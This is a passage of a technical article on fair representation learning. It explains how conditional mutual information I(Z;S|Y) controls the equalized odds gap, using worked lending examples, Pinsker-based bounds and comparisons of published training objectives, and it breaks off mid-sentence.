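# Reducing the equalized odds gap with information-bottleneck fair representations

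## Equalized odds, mutual information and learned representations

A fair representation is an encoding of data about people that keeps information useful for predicting an outcome, such as whether a borrower repays, and drops information that reveals a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. Machine-learning researchers have built such encodings since about 2013 for decisions like lending, hiring and bail. One way to build them is to train the encoder on an information-theoretic objective that rewards information about the outcome and penalizes information about the sensitive attribute. With the right penalty, classifiers that use the encoding satisfy equalized odds, meaning that they make errors at similar rates in every group.

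The input X is everything a lender has on file about a person. Y is the true label (1 if the person repays, 0 if not) and S is the sensitive attribute. An encoder turns X into a representation Z, and a classifier turns Z into a prediction Ŷ, where Ŷ = 1 means the lender approves the loan.

### Error rates in two groups

Suppose a lender tests a classifier on 200 past borrowers, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and already knows which of them repaid.

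| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 60 | 40 |
| Repaid, and the classifier approves | 48 | 24 |
| Defaulted | 40 | 60 |
| Defaulted, and the classifier approves | 12 | 12 |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 20% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 36% |

The true-positive rate is the share of repayers whom the classifier approves, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1). The false-positive rate is the share of defaulters whom it approves, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0). Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalized odds as the requirement that Ŷ and S be independent given Y. For yes-or-no decisions this comes down to two equations, one for each value of y:

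P(Ŷ=1 | S=A, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=B, Y=y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The classifier in the table fails both, since its true-positive rates differ by 20 percentage points and its false-positive rates by 10. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the two differences, here 0.20. Some papers instead average the differences (0.15) or add them (0.30), so published gaps are not always comparable. Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates.

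Demographic parity ignores the label and requires equal approval rates across groups. The classifier misses that too, by 24 points. The base rates, meaning the shares of each group that repay, are 60% and 40%, so even a perfect classifier, which approves exactly the people who repay, would miss demographic parity by 20 points while having an equalized odds gap of zero. This was one of two objections that Hardt and colleagues raised to parity. The other was that parity allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen without ill will when there is little training data on the second group.

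A weakness of equalized odds is that it treats the labels as correct. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019) note in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Representation Learning* that conditioning on the label may be the wrong choice where discrimination has already affected the labels.

It also competes with the idea that an approval should mean the same thing in both groups. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved people who do repay: 80% in group A (48 of 60) and 67% in group B (24 of 36). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) ties the quantities together. With p for the base rate, and TPR and FPR for the true- and false-positive rates,

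FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their error rates cannot all match unless the classifier makes no false approvals.

Unequal error rates became a public dispute when Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) examined COMPAS in *Machine Bias* and Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, rejected their analysis. US courts used COMPAS, a commercial score, to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants had a low score.

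### Why change the representation and not one classifier

A lender concerned about a single classifier can correct it with the method of Hardt and colleagues, which applies a different threshold to the classifier's score for each group, with some randomization where necessary. The method doesn't change the training pipeline, but it requires S at decision time and corrects only that one classifier.

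Deleting the column that holds S does not remove the information about S from the data, because other columns act as proxies for it. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel et al., 2024) gives the example of ZIP codes, which correlate with ethnicity in the United States and elsewhere.

The main reason to work on the representation is that different parties may build the encoder and the classifier. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) imagined an impartial party that builds the encoder and a vendor that trains whatever classifier it likes, but only on the encoder's output. McNamara and colleagues add a regulator. In their example, a credit bureau cleans the data, a bank uses the cleaned data to make lending decisions, and a government authority oversees both. The bank may care only about accuracy, or it may actively want to discriminate. In *Learning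 Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) also considered third parties whose objectives are unknown in advance. If the encoder has removed the right information, every downstream classifier (any classifier later trained on Z) inherits the resulting fairness property.

That protection limits the bank's choice of decision rules. A bank trusted with the original data can use any rule based on X, while a bank with only Z has fewer to choose from. Its best achievable balance of accuracy and fairness is therefore no better and often worse, a difference McNamara and colleagues call the "cost of mistrust". Cerrato and colleagues argue that the separation of roles is the only advantage unique to fair representations, and that someone who may use S at decision time should prefer post-processing. The approach therefore makes most sense when the people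 who clean the data are not the people who use it.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For the prediction Ŷ,

H(Ŷ) = −Σ p(ŷ) ln p(ŷ).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has entropy ln 2 = 0.693 nats, and a certain outcome has zero. The classifier in the table approves 96 of 200 people, or 48%, so H(Ŷ) is 0.692 nats, almost the same as for a fair coin. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one variable after learning another. The entropy of the approval decision is 0.673 nats within group A and 0.653 within group B, so the average, H(Ŷ|S), is 0.663 nats.

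The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) ln( p(i)/q(i) ).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Group A's split between approval and refusal is (0.60, 0.40), and the overall split is (0.48, 0.52). Group A's divergence from the overall split is 0.60 ln(0.60/0.48) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.52) = 0.0289 nats. Group B's is 0.0293 nats.

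Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning the other:

I(Ŷ;S) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|S) = Σ p(ŷ,s) ln( p(ŷ,s) / (p(ŷ)p(s)) ).

Mutual information also equals the average divergence between each group's distribution and the pooled one, so here it is the mean of the two numbers above, 0.0291 nats. It is symmetric, and zero only if the variables are independent. A leakage that looks negligible in nats can accompany a large difference between groups. In this example, the prediction reveals about 4% of the maximum possible information about S, which is 0.693 nats, yet the approval rates are 24 percentage points apart.

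Conditional mutual information repeats the calculation among people with the same value of a third variable and then averages:

I(Ŷ;S|Y) = Σ p(y) I(Ŷ;S | Y=y).

The mutual information between the prediction and group membership is 0.0235 nats among the 100 repayers and 0.0065 nats among the 100 defaulters. Half of the people have each label, so I(Ŷ;S|Y) is the average of the two, 0.0150 nats. It is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. For the perfect classifier (Ŷ = Y), I(Ŷ;S|Y) is zero, but I(Ŷ;S) is 0.0201 nats because the base rates differ.

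Both measures apply equally to a representation. I(Z;S) is its marginal leakage, and I(Z;S|Y) is its conditional leakage, the one that matches equalized odds. The chain rule connects them. It splits the information that Z carries about S and Y together in two ways:

I(Z;S,Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;S|Y) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S).

Rearranging gives I(Z;S|Y) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S) − I(Z;Y). The table's values satisfy this identity with Ŷ in place of Z: 0.0291 + 0.1062 − 0.1203 = 0.0150. The two leakages, I(Z;S) and I(Z;S|Y), differ by I(Z;Y|S) − I(Z;Y), so an encoder can lower one without lowering the other.

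### Processing cannot add information about S

The notation S–X–Z describes a Markov chain in which S and Z are independent given X, or p(z | x, s) = p(z | x). This holds whenever the encoder uses only X, possibly with independent random noise, and fails if the encoder also receives S as a separate input that X does not contain. If the downstream classifier uses only Z, the chain extends to S–X–Z–Ŷ.

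The data processing inequality states that information about S can only stay level or shrink along such a chain:

I(S;Ŷ) ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X).

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) point out that the data processing inequality holds whether the processing is deterministic or random. By the chain rule, I(S;Z,Ŷ) equals both I(S;Z) + I(S;Ŷ|Z) and I(S;Ŷ) + I(S;Z|Ŷ). The term I(S;Ŷ|Z) is zero because Ŷ depends only on Z, and I(S;Z|Ŷ) cannot be negative, so I(S;Ŷ) cannot exceed I(S;Z).

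The same argument works separately among repayers and among defaulters, which gives I(Ŷ;S|Y) ≤ I(Z;S|Y). If the conditional leakage of Z is zero, every classifier that uses Z alone satisfies equalized odds, whoever trains it. Hardt and colleagues similarly observed that if a one-dimensional score satisfies equalized odds, so does any threshold on it or any other predictor that uses only the score. If a bank adds its own data to Z, such as a postal code, its classifier no longer uses Z alone, and the inequality no longer has to hold.

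The inequality also doesn't guarantee that an encoder removes any information about S. If an encoder maps different inputs to different codes, it is reversible, so I(Z;S) equals I(X;S). Cerrato and colleagues argue that, in exact arithmetic, deterministic neural networks with one-to-one activation functions such as the sigmoid therefore keep all the information about S, though it may be harder for a classifier to extract. Encoders that add noise or round their output coarsely can discard some of this information, which is one reason to prefer a random encoder p(z | x) to a fixed function.

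### The information bottleneck

The idea of trading one mutual information against another came from work on compression. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from the problem that a lossy code must throw something away, and that standard theory leaves it to the engineer to say what matters. They used speech as an example. A transcript is far smaller than the recording and loses nothing about the words, but it is a poor summary for someone who wants to identify the speaker. Their answer was to let a second variable, Y, define what is relevant, and to choose the encoder that minimizes

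I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term penalizes each nat of information that Z retains about the input, and the second rewards each nat about the label. The multiplier β ≥ 0 sets their relative weight. At β = 0 only compression counts, and the best encoder maps everyone to the same point. As β approaches infinity, the code becomes arbitrarily detailed. A second convention, used in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), puts the multiplier on the other term and maximizes I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X), so a larger β means more compression. Comparing values of β between papers therefore requires checking which form each one uses.

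Tishby and colleagues showed that the best encoder satisfies

p(z | x) = p(z)/N(x,β) × exp( −β D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z) ) ),

where N(x,β) makes the probabilities sum to one. An input x goes mostly to those codes whose typical label distribution resembles its own. The formula is not a ready-made solution, because p(z) and p(y|z) themselves depend on the encoder, but one can start from a guess and update the three distributions in turn until they settle.

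In this formula, x matters only through p(y|x), so the encoder treats two applicants with the same chance of repaying the same way, whatever else distinguishes them. Compression alone therefore removes only the part of the sensitive attribute S that has no bearing on predicted repayment. Where the groups differ in predicted risk, a code that sorts people by risk also sorts them by group to some degree, and this can remain true even among people who all repaid. The objective does not include S, so a fair version needs another term.

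### How the two lines of work met

Zemel and colleagues created the first learned fair representation in 2013 without computing any mutual information. Their encoder assigned each person probabilistically to one of K "prototypes", points in the same space as the inputs. The objective was a weighted sum of three penalties: one for differences between the groups' average assignments to each prototype, one for error in reconstructing X from the prototypes and one for error in predicting Y. They cited the information bottleneck as related work and explained that Tishby's method removes information about all of X, while theirs tries to remove only information about S and keep the rest. They targeted demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds three years later and achieved it by adjusting finished predictors, not by learning representations.

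Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018), in *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, combined the two by looking for the encoder that keeps the most information about Y while limiting both I(X;Z), as in the bottleneck, and the conditional leakage I(Z;S|Y). The limit on I(X;Z) was also meant to prevent overfitting to a finite sample. Their work was theoretical and left tests on real data to the future. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) arrived at the same conditional quantity from the premise that a fairness notion for representations has to cover any classifier a user might train on Z. Madras and colleagues meanwhile pursued equalized odds with an adversary, a second network trained to recover S.

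Later work turned the idea into practical training methods. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) matched marginal leakage to demographic parity and conditional leakage to equalized odds, and gave tractability as the main reason for choosing mutual information. *Fair Representations by Compression* (2021) returned to the bottleneck's original emphasis on compression. Its decoder receives S through a side channel when it reconstructs X, so encoding S would lengthen the code without improving the reconstruction, and stronger compression removes information about S. The method needs no labels, which is also why it addresses marginal leakage and not equalized odds.

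Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint*, maximize I(Z;Y) while requiring I(Z;S|Y) to be exactly zero, and they obtain closed-form solutions in some cases where Z is also nearly independent of S. They assume that X and S are related only through Y. But under that assumption I(X;S|Y) is already zero, so by the data processing inequality every encoder of X satisfies equalized odds. Loan data rarely satisfy this assumption. Postal code is informative about ethnicity even among people who all repaid, and an encoder for equalized odds has to remove that remaining information.

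## Which information quantity controls the equalized odds gap

The conditional leakage I(Z;S|Y) controls the equalized odds gap. Many methods instead penalize the marginal leakage I(Z;S), which controls demographic parity but does not by itself limit the equalized odds gap. For example, *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) looks for the encoder that keeps the most information about Y while holding I(Z;S) below a chosen ε. Such an encoder can equalize approval rates and still leave the groups with very different error rates.

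### Zero leakage

The data processing inequality implies that zero conditional leakage gives equalized odds. A direct proof takes three steps and shows where each assumption is needed.

First, conditional leakage is a weighted average over the two labels:

I(Z;S|Y) = p(0) I₀ + p(1) I₁,

where p(y) is the share of people with label y and I_y is short for I(Z;S | Y=y). Neither I₀ nor I₁ can be negative, so if the average is zero, both are zero. Among people with the same label, Z and S are then independent, so the codes have the same distribution in every group:

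p(z | s, y) = p(z | y).

Second, let r(z) be the probability that a downstream classifier approves a person with code z. It is 0 or 1 for a deterministic classifier and can lie in between for a randomized one. The classifier sees only Z, so r(z) is the same for everyone with that code, whatever their group or label. The approval rate among people in group s with label y is then

P(Ŷ=1 | s, y) = Σ r(z) p(z | s, y), summed over all codes z.

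Third, we replace p(z | s, y) with p(z | y). The right-hand side becomes Σ r(z) p(z | y), which does not depend on s. The true-positive rates (y = 1) and false-positive rates (y = 0) are therefore equal across values of s. The proof uses no property of r, so the result holds for every classifier on Z.

Ghassami and colleagues use the same condition with any number of groups and labels. Equal opportunity concerns only people with a positive label, so I₁ = 0 is enough. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* uses only that term for equal opportunity.

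The same three steps without y prove the corresponding result for demographic parity. If I(Z;S) = 0, then p(z | s) = p(z), so the approval rate Σ r(z) p(z) is the same in every group. But this proof does not constrain the approval rates among repayers and among defaulters separately.

### Equal approval rates with unequal errors

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 borrowers, and 60% of group A and 30% of group B repay. The representation Z is a single bit, and the lender approves everyone with Z = 1. One encoder equalizes approval rates between the groups, and another equalizes error rates.

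| | Equal-approval encoder, group A | Equal-approval encoder, group B | Equal-error encoder, group A | Equal-error encoder, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 600 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| Repaid, and the lender approves | 420 | 240 | 480 | 240 |
| Defaulted | 400 | 700 | 400 | 700 |
| Defaulted, and the lender approves | 30 | 210 | 80 | 140 |
| True-positive rate | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 7.5% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
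| Approval rate | 45% | 45% | 56% | 38% |

With the equal-approval encoder, the lender approves 450 people in each group. Z is independent of S, so the marginal leakage is exactly zero. But the lender approves defaulters four times as often in group B as in group A. The false-positive rates differ by 0.225 and the true-positive rates by 0.10, so the equalized odds gap is 0.225. The conditional leakage is 0.0059 nats among repayers, who make up 45% of the borrowers, and 0.0390 nats among defaulters, for a weighted average of 0.024 nats.

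The equal-error encoder has zero equalized odds gap and zero conditional leakage. Its marginal leakage is 0.016 nats, because a larger share of group A repays and the encoder gives repayers Z = 1 more often. The approval rates differ by 18 percentage points, which is the difference in base rates (0.3) times the difference between the true- and false-positive rates (0.6). An auditor who looked only at I(Z;S) would rank the two encoders in the wrong order for equalized odds.

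Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, explain the disagreement by splitting each leakage into two non-negative parts:

I(Ŷ;S) = unique + redundant,
I(Ŷ;S|Y) = unique + synergistic.

The unique part is information about S that the prediction carries and the label does not, and it counts against both parity and equalized odds. The redundant part is information about S that the prediction and the label share, as when repayment correlates with group, and it counts only against parity. The synergistic part is information about S that the prediction and the label provide only in combination, and it counts only against equalized odds. With the equal-approval encoder, the marginal leakage is zero, so the unique and redundant parts are both zero and the whole 0.024 nats is synergistic. With the equal-error encoder, the whole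 0.016 nats is redundant.

Hamman and Dutta also give an extreme hiring example. The base rates are equal, and the employer hires exactly the qualified candidates from one group and exactly the unqualified ones from the other. Both groups have the same hiring rate, so the marginal leakage is zero. The conditional leakage is one bit, or 0.69 nats, and the equalized odds gap is 1, its maximum. Therefore, no bound on the equalized odds gap can depend on I(Z;S) alone.

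The same conflict appears on real data. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* compares versions of Madras and colleagues' adversarial method on UCI Adult, 1994 US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The version trained for demographic parity had a parity gap of 0.029, but its between-group differences in true- and false-positive rates added up to 0.244. For the version trained for equalized odds, that sum was 0.074 and the parity gap was 0.125.

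Penalizing another measure of error is also an unreliable substitute. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the same data, penalizing the information that S carries about whether a prediction is correct. Overall accuracy became more equal between groups, as they intended, but the differences in true-positive rates grew substantially. This is possible because two groups with the same accuracy can have different mixes of false approvals and false refusals.

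### A bound for small leakage

Trained encoders rarely reach a leakage of exactly zero, so a developer needs to know how large the gap can be when the leakage is small. The data processing inequality does not answer this, because it compares one information quantity with another and says nothing about rates. Pinsker's inequality fills in the missing step. It relates the Kullback-Leibler divergence to the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

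D(P‖Q) ≥ 2 × (total variation distance between P and Q)².

Among people with label y, π is group A's share, P_A and P_B are the distributions of Z in the two groups, and d is the total variation distance between P_A and P_B. For any classifier on Z, the two groups' approval rates within this class differ by at most d. A classifier reaches d by approving exactly the values of Z that are more common in group A.

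The pooled distribution is M = πP_A + (1−π)P_B. Group A's distribution lies at a distance of (1−π)d from M, and group B's at a distance of πd. The mutual information I_y is the average divergence from M, weighted by group size, so Pinsker's inequality gives

I_y = π D(P_A‖M) + (1−π) D(P_B‖M)
≥ 2π(1−π)²d² + 2(1−π)π²d²
= 2π(1−π)d².

Conditional leakage includes this class with weight p(y), so I_y is at most I(Z;S|Y)/p(y). Solving for d gives

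gap in class y ≤ √( I(Z;S|Y) / (2 p(y) π(1−π)) ).

The overall equalized odds gap is at most the larger of the two values, one for repayers and one for defaulters.

In the equal-approval example, defaulters make up 55% of all borrowers, and group A's share of them is 4/11. With a leakage of 0.0241 nats, the bound for defaulters is 0.31, compared with an actual difference of 0.225. For repayers, the bound is 0.35 and the actual difference is only 0.10. The bound for repayers is so loose because it allows for all the leakage to occur among them, when most of it occurs among defaulters. A developer who knows I₀ and I₁ separately can use the tighter bound √(I_y / (2π(1−π))), which is 0.29 for defaulters and 0.115 for repayers. Reporting the two terms as well as their average is therefore worthwhile.

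The bound on the equalized odds gap grows with the square root of the leakage, so cutting the leakage by a factor of four only halves the bound. The bound also depends heavily on the sizes of the classes and groups.

| Share of people with the label, p(y) | One group's share among them, π | Largest gap that 0.01 nats allows | Leakage that guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00063 nats |
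| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.00020 nats |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.00005 nats |

The middle row describes an ordinary situation, in which a quarter of applicants have the label and a minority makes up a fifth of that quarter. A leakage of 0.01 nats permits a gap of 0.35 here, even though it is only about 1.4% of the maximum for a binary sensitive attribute. A gap close to this bound can occur. If the lender approves 77% of the minority and 43% of the majority in that class, and the other class leaks nothing, the total conditional leakage is 0.0097 nats and the gap is 0.34.

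Very small groups are an even harder case. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) gives an example of two binary variables that always agree, where one value is rare. Their correlation is 1, yet their mutual information approaches zero as the rare value becomes rarer. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of a class, and a lender refuses every member of the group but approves everyone else in the class. The gap is 1, but the leakage within that class is only 0.008 nats. A single threshold on leakage therefore cannot protect groups of very different sizes equally well.

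Changing the weights is a partial remedy. For equalized odds, Monnier and colleagues use λ₀I₀ + λ₁I₁, where the weights can be any positive numbers. If both weights are 1, the factor p(y) drops out of the bound. In the middle row of the table, a limit of 0.01 nats on the unweighted sum would guarantee a gap of at most 0.18 instead of 0.35. The factor π(1−π) remains, so this helps with rare labels but not with small groups.

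The derivation also extends to more than two groups. For groups i and j with shares π_i and π_j of the class, the difference in rates is at most

√( I(Z;S|Y) (π_i + π_j) / (2 p(y) π_i π_j) ).

With two groups the shares add up to 1, and the formula reduces to the one above.

### The parity theorem of Gupta and colleagues

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, proved a result of this kind for demographic parity. Earlier work had justified a penalty on I(Z;S) with the data processing inequality, and they pointed out that the inequality alone implies nothing about the difference in approval rates. Their theorem applies to any decision rule that acts only on Z. If Δ is the difference in approval rates and π is now one group's share of the whole population, then

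I(Z;S) ≥ (1−π) f(πΔ) + π f((1−π)Δ),

where f(v) is the larger of ln((2+v)/(2−v)) − 2v/(2+v) and v²/2 + v⁴/36 + v⁶/288. The right-hand side increases with Δ, so an upper limit on the leakage is also an upper limit on Δ. For small differences the right-hand side is about π(1−π)Δ²/2, which gives

Δ ≤ √( 2 I(Z;S) / (π(1−π)) ).

The proof follows the same path as the derivation above. It first bounds the difference in approval rates by a distance between the groups' distributions of Z, and then bounds that distance by the mutual information, using a refinement of Pinsker's inequality. However, the distance in the proof is the full sum of absolute differences between the two distributions, and half of it would have been enough. The full sum counts both the codes that are more common in group A and those that are more common in group B, and these contribute equal amounts. A classifier gains only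 from approving one of the two sets. With the halved distance, the limit on Δ becomes half as large:

Δ ≤ √( I(Z;S) / (2π(1−π)) ).

The equal-error encoder has a marginal leakage of 0.0163 nats, and the groups are equal in size. The theorem as Gupta and colleagues state it allows a parity gap of up to 0.36, and the halved version allows up to 0.181. The actual gap is 0.180. The halved bound is nearly exact because the lender approves close to half of all borrowers, and Pinsker's inequality is tightest near one half. The corresponding bound was less accurate for defaulters in the equal-approval example because the lender approves only 22% of them.

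Gupta and colleagues compared the theorem with representations they trained on Adult at various penalty strengths. Parity gaps fell as leakage fell, and the measured leakage was always above the theoretical minimum for the observed gap. They left equalized odds to future work. Applying their argument separately to people with each label, as in the previous derivation, extends it to equalized odds.

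Such bounds may be less useful in practice. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that earlier upper bounds on the parity gap were typically too loose to give a guarantee without sacrificing too much predictive usefulness, and concluded that it was better to bound the gap of a strong adversarial classifier directly. This is a reason not to use leakage as a certificate, but leakage can still work as a training penalty, because an encoder can reduce the gap well below the level that the bound guarantees.

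### Xu's bound on conditional covariance

Xu takes a more general approach and bounds covariance, which measures how far two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Let h be any bounded function of the prediction and g any bounded function of the sensitive attribute, each with an average of zero among people with every label. Xu proves that

average over labels of |E[h(Ŷ) g(S) | Y]| ≤ ‖h‖ ‖g‖ √( 2 I(Ŷ;S|Y) ),

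where ‖h‖ and ‖g‖ are the largest absolute values of the two functions. The proof applies Pinsker's inequality within each label and then averages. Nothing in it requires a binary prediction, so the result also covers scores and representations, and it allows many labels and many groups. An auditor who tests for a link between predictions and group membership with any bounded pair of functions will find only a weak one if the leakage is small.

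In the binary case, if the two groups have different base rates, only the zero function meets the condition on the averages, because no other function of S averages to zero among both repayers and defaulters. The theorem as stated therefore does not constrain the lender's error rates. We can solve this by applying Xu's underlying lemma, which bounds covariance by mutual information, separately to repayers and defaulters.

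Turning the result into a difference in rates requires one more identity. Luo and colleagues show that for a binary prediction and two groups, coded as 0 and 1, the parity gap equals |Cov(Ŷ,S)| / Var(S). The variance of S is π(1−π). Within a label class, the same identity gives

gap in class y = |Cov(Ŷ,S | Y=y)| / (π(1−π)).

For the defaulters in the equal-approval example, I₀ is 0.0390 nats and π(1−π) is 0.231. With Ŷ and S coded as 0 and 1, the lemma limits the covariance to 0.279 and therefore the gap to 1.21, which is uninformative because a gap cannot exceed 1. Coding both variables as −½ and ½ leaves the covariance unchanged but halves the largest absolute value of each function. This lowers the limit on the gap to 0.30, close to the 0.29 from the direct derivation. The two limits are equal when the groups are the same size within the class, and otherwise the direct one is tighter.

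For the equalized odds gap, the direct bound is simpler than Xu's theorem and at least as good. Xu's theorem is more useful when there is no single pair of rates to compare, as in one of Xu's experiments, where a model predicts one of 20 occupations for people in nine racial groups. But the theorem limits an average over labels, so a strong dependence within a rare label can remain even when the average is small.

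### Conditions for the guarantee

All of these results describe the population, meaning the true joint distribution of X, Y, S and Z. They hold only under certain conditions, any of which can fail even if the encoder doesn't change.

The guarantee requires the decision to depend on Z alone, apart from independent randomness. With the equal-error encoder, a lender who also sees S could approve everyone in group A and follow Z in group B. The false-positive rates would then be 100% in group A and 20% in group B, even though Z still has no conditional leakage. Access to the original data X has a similar effect when X contains proxies for S.

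Extra data can cause problems even if it seems harmless by itself. If the lender combines Z with some other information W, the relevant quantity is

I(Z,W;S|Y) = I(Z;S|Y) + I(W;S|Z,Y).

The second term can be large even when W alone carries no information about S. Hamman and Dutta mention the digits of a ZIP code, which together may carry a lot of information about race even when no single digit carries any. Testing W alone would miss this, so a developer has to test Z and W together.

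The encoder must also satisfy the condition for the same label that the evaluation uses. Independence given one outcome, such as default within a year, does not imply independence given another, such as default within three years, so errors in the labels or a new prediction task can undo the result. Parity, by contrast, does not involve a label, so a representation can keep the parity gap small for every downstream model and task, as Luo and colleagues require of a fair representation.

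Every combination of label and group has to occur. Suppose that everyone in group A repays and everyone in group B defaults. Y then determines S, so I(Z;S|Y) is zero even if Z is a copy of S. The false-positive rate in group A and the true-positive rate in group B are undefined, because group A has no defaulters and group B has no repayers. Monnier and colleagues assume in their proofs that every group has members within the label class, and Xu uses a similar overlap condition in a theorem on the performance lost by enforcing equalized odds. Rare combinations satisfy the condition, but they weaken the bound by making π(1−π) or p(y) small.

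Finally, the bound needs the true leakage or an upper limit on it. Developers commonly estimate leakage by training a classifier to predict S from Z, but Gupta and colleagues point out that this gives a lower limit, which can be far too low if the classifier is too simple. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* notes that its own adversarial estimate is guaranteed to be an upper limit only when the adversary is optimal. Luo and colleagues add that overfitting can make even a valid upper-bound formula give too low a value when a developer computes it from training data.

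Such an error can make the bound too low. If an estimator returned 0.002 nats for the equal-approval encoder instead of 0.024, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.09 on the difference in false-positive rates, but the actual difference is 0.225.

### Why one fair classifier is not enough

Zero conditional leakage implies that every classifier on Z satisfies equalized odds, but the reverse does not follow from a single fair classifier. A trivial example is a lender that approves everyone. Its true- and false-positive rates are 100% in both groups, whatever the representation contains. The same problem affects useful classifiers. Suppose an encoder sorts the borrowers from the earlier example into three risk codes, with these distributions:

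| | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Group B, repaid | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Either group, defaulted | 80% | 15% | 5% |

A lender that approves everyone with a middle or high score has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups. These rates match those of the equal-error encoder, and the equalized odds gap is zero. If the lender later approves only high scores, the true-positive rate is 20% in group A and 60% in group B. The gap is then 0.40, even though the encoder and the population are the same. The conditional leakage of the three-code representation is 0.042 nats under either policy. The lenient classifier merges the two codes that differ between the groups, so its leakage, I(Ŷ;S|Y), is zero.

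Xu observed a similar effect on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Several of the methods Xu compared predicted probabilities that still depended considerably on the sensitive attribute. When Xu converted the probabilities to yes-or-no decisions with a tuned threshold, the dependence fell sharply and the methods looked much fairer. A different threshold might not have the same effect.

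The reverse implication holds if every possible classifier satisfies equalized odds. For any set of codes, one of those classifiers approves exactly the people whose code is in the set. If all these classifiers have equal approval rates across groups among people with the same label, then every set of codes is equally common in both groups given the label, so I(Z;S|Y) = 0. For a one-bit representation, it is enough to check the classifier that approves exactly the people with Z = 1. One classifier is not enough when there are three or more codes, and the number of deterministic classifiers doubles with each additional code.

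## Writing the training objective

An encoder that gives everyone the same code has zero conditional leakage, but nobody can predict repayment from its output. A training objective therefore needs one term that rewards information about the label and another that penalizes information about the sensitive attribute. Published objectives use different versions of these two terms, and some versions can widen the equalized odds gap.

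One identity makes the objectives comparable. If the encoder uses only X, then S and Y carry no information about Z beyond what X already provides, so I(X;Z) equals I(Z;X,S,Y). The chain rule splits this into three parts:

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;S|Y) + I(X;Z|S,Y).

The first part is information about the label, and the second is the conditional leakage. The last part is residual information, which is the details in a person's file that neither the label nor the group accounts for, such as the month they opened their account.

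### Compression alone

Residual information cannot be negative, so dropping it from the identity gives an upper limit on the conditional leakage:

I(Z;S|Y) ≤ I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y).

A developer with no data on S can therefore limit conditional leakage by keeping little in Z except information about the label. The plain information bottleneck does this when it minimizes I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y). Substituting the identity gives

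I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y) = I(Z;S|Y) + I(X;Z|S,Y) − (β−1) I(Z;Y).

The plain bottleneck already penalizes conditional leakage, although S does not appear in its objective. But the leakage has a weight of 1, the same as harmless residual detail, and the developer cannot raise it separately. With β = 10, a change to the encoder that adds 0.01 nats of information about the label and 0.08 nats of conditional leakage still lowers the objective. If the groups are the same size and the labels are equally common, 0.08 nats of leakage allows an equalized odds gap of up to 0.57.

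The upper limit is also very loose, because it counts all residual information as leakage. Suppose the equal-approval and equal-error encoders from the previous section are both deterministic functions of X, so that I(X;Z) is the entropy of Z. For the equal-approval encoder, the limit is 0.688 − 0.139 = 0.549 nats, while the actual conditional leakage is 0.024 nats. A leakage of 0.549 nats would be compatible with any equalized odds gap. For the equal-error encoder, the limit is 0.500 nats and the actual leakage is zero.

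More compression does not solve this. Suppose every applicant has some chance of repaying and some chance of defaulting. If the limit is zero, Z is independent of X among people with the same label, so p(z|x,y) = p(z|y). The encoder does not take the label as input, so p(z|x,y) = p(z|x) as well. It follows that p(z|x) is the same for every applicant, which makes the representation useless.

*Fair Representations by Compression* also relies on compression, but starts from a penalty on the marginal leakage. The initial problem is to maximize I(X;Z,S) − γI(Z;S), which means keeping enough in Z to reconstruct X with the help of S while removing information about S. Because the encoder uses only X,

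I(Z;S) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S).

Substituting this, dropping the constant I(X;S) and dividing by 1+γ turns the problem into minimizing

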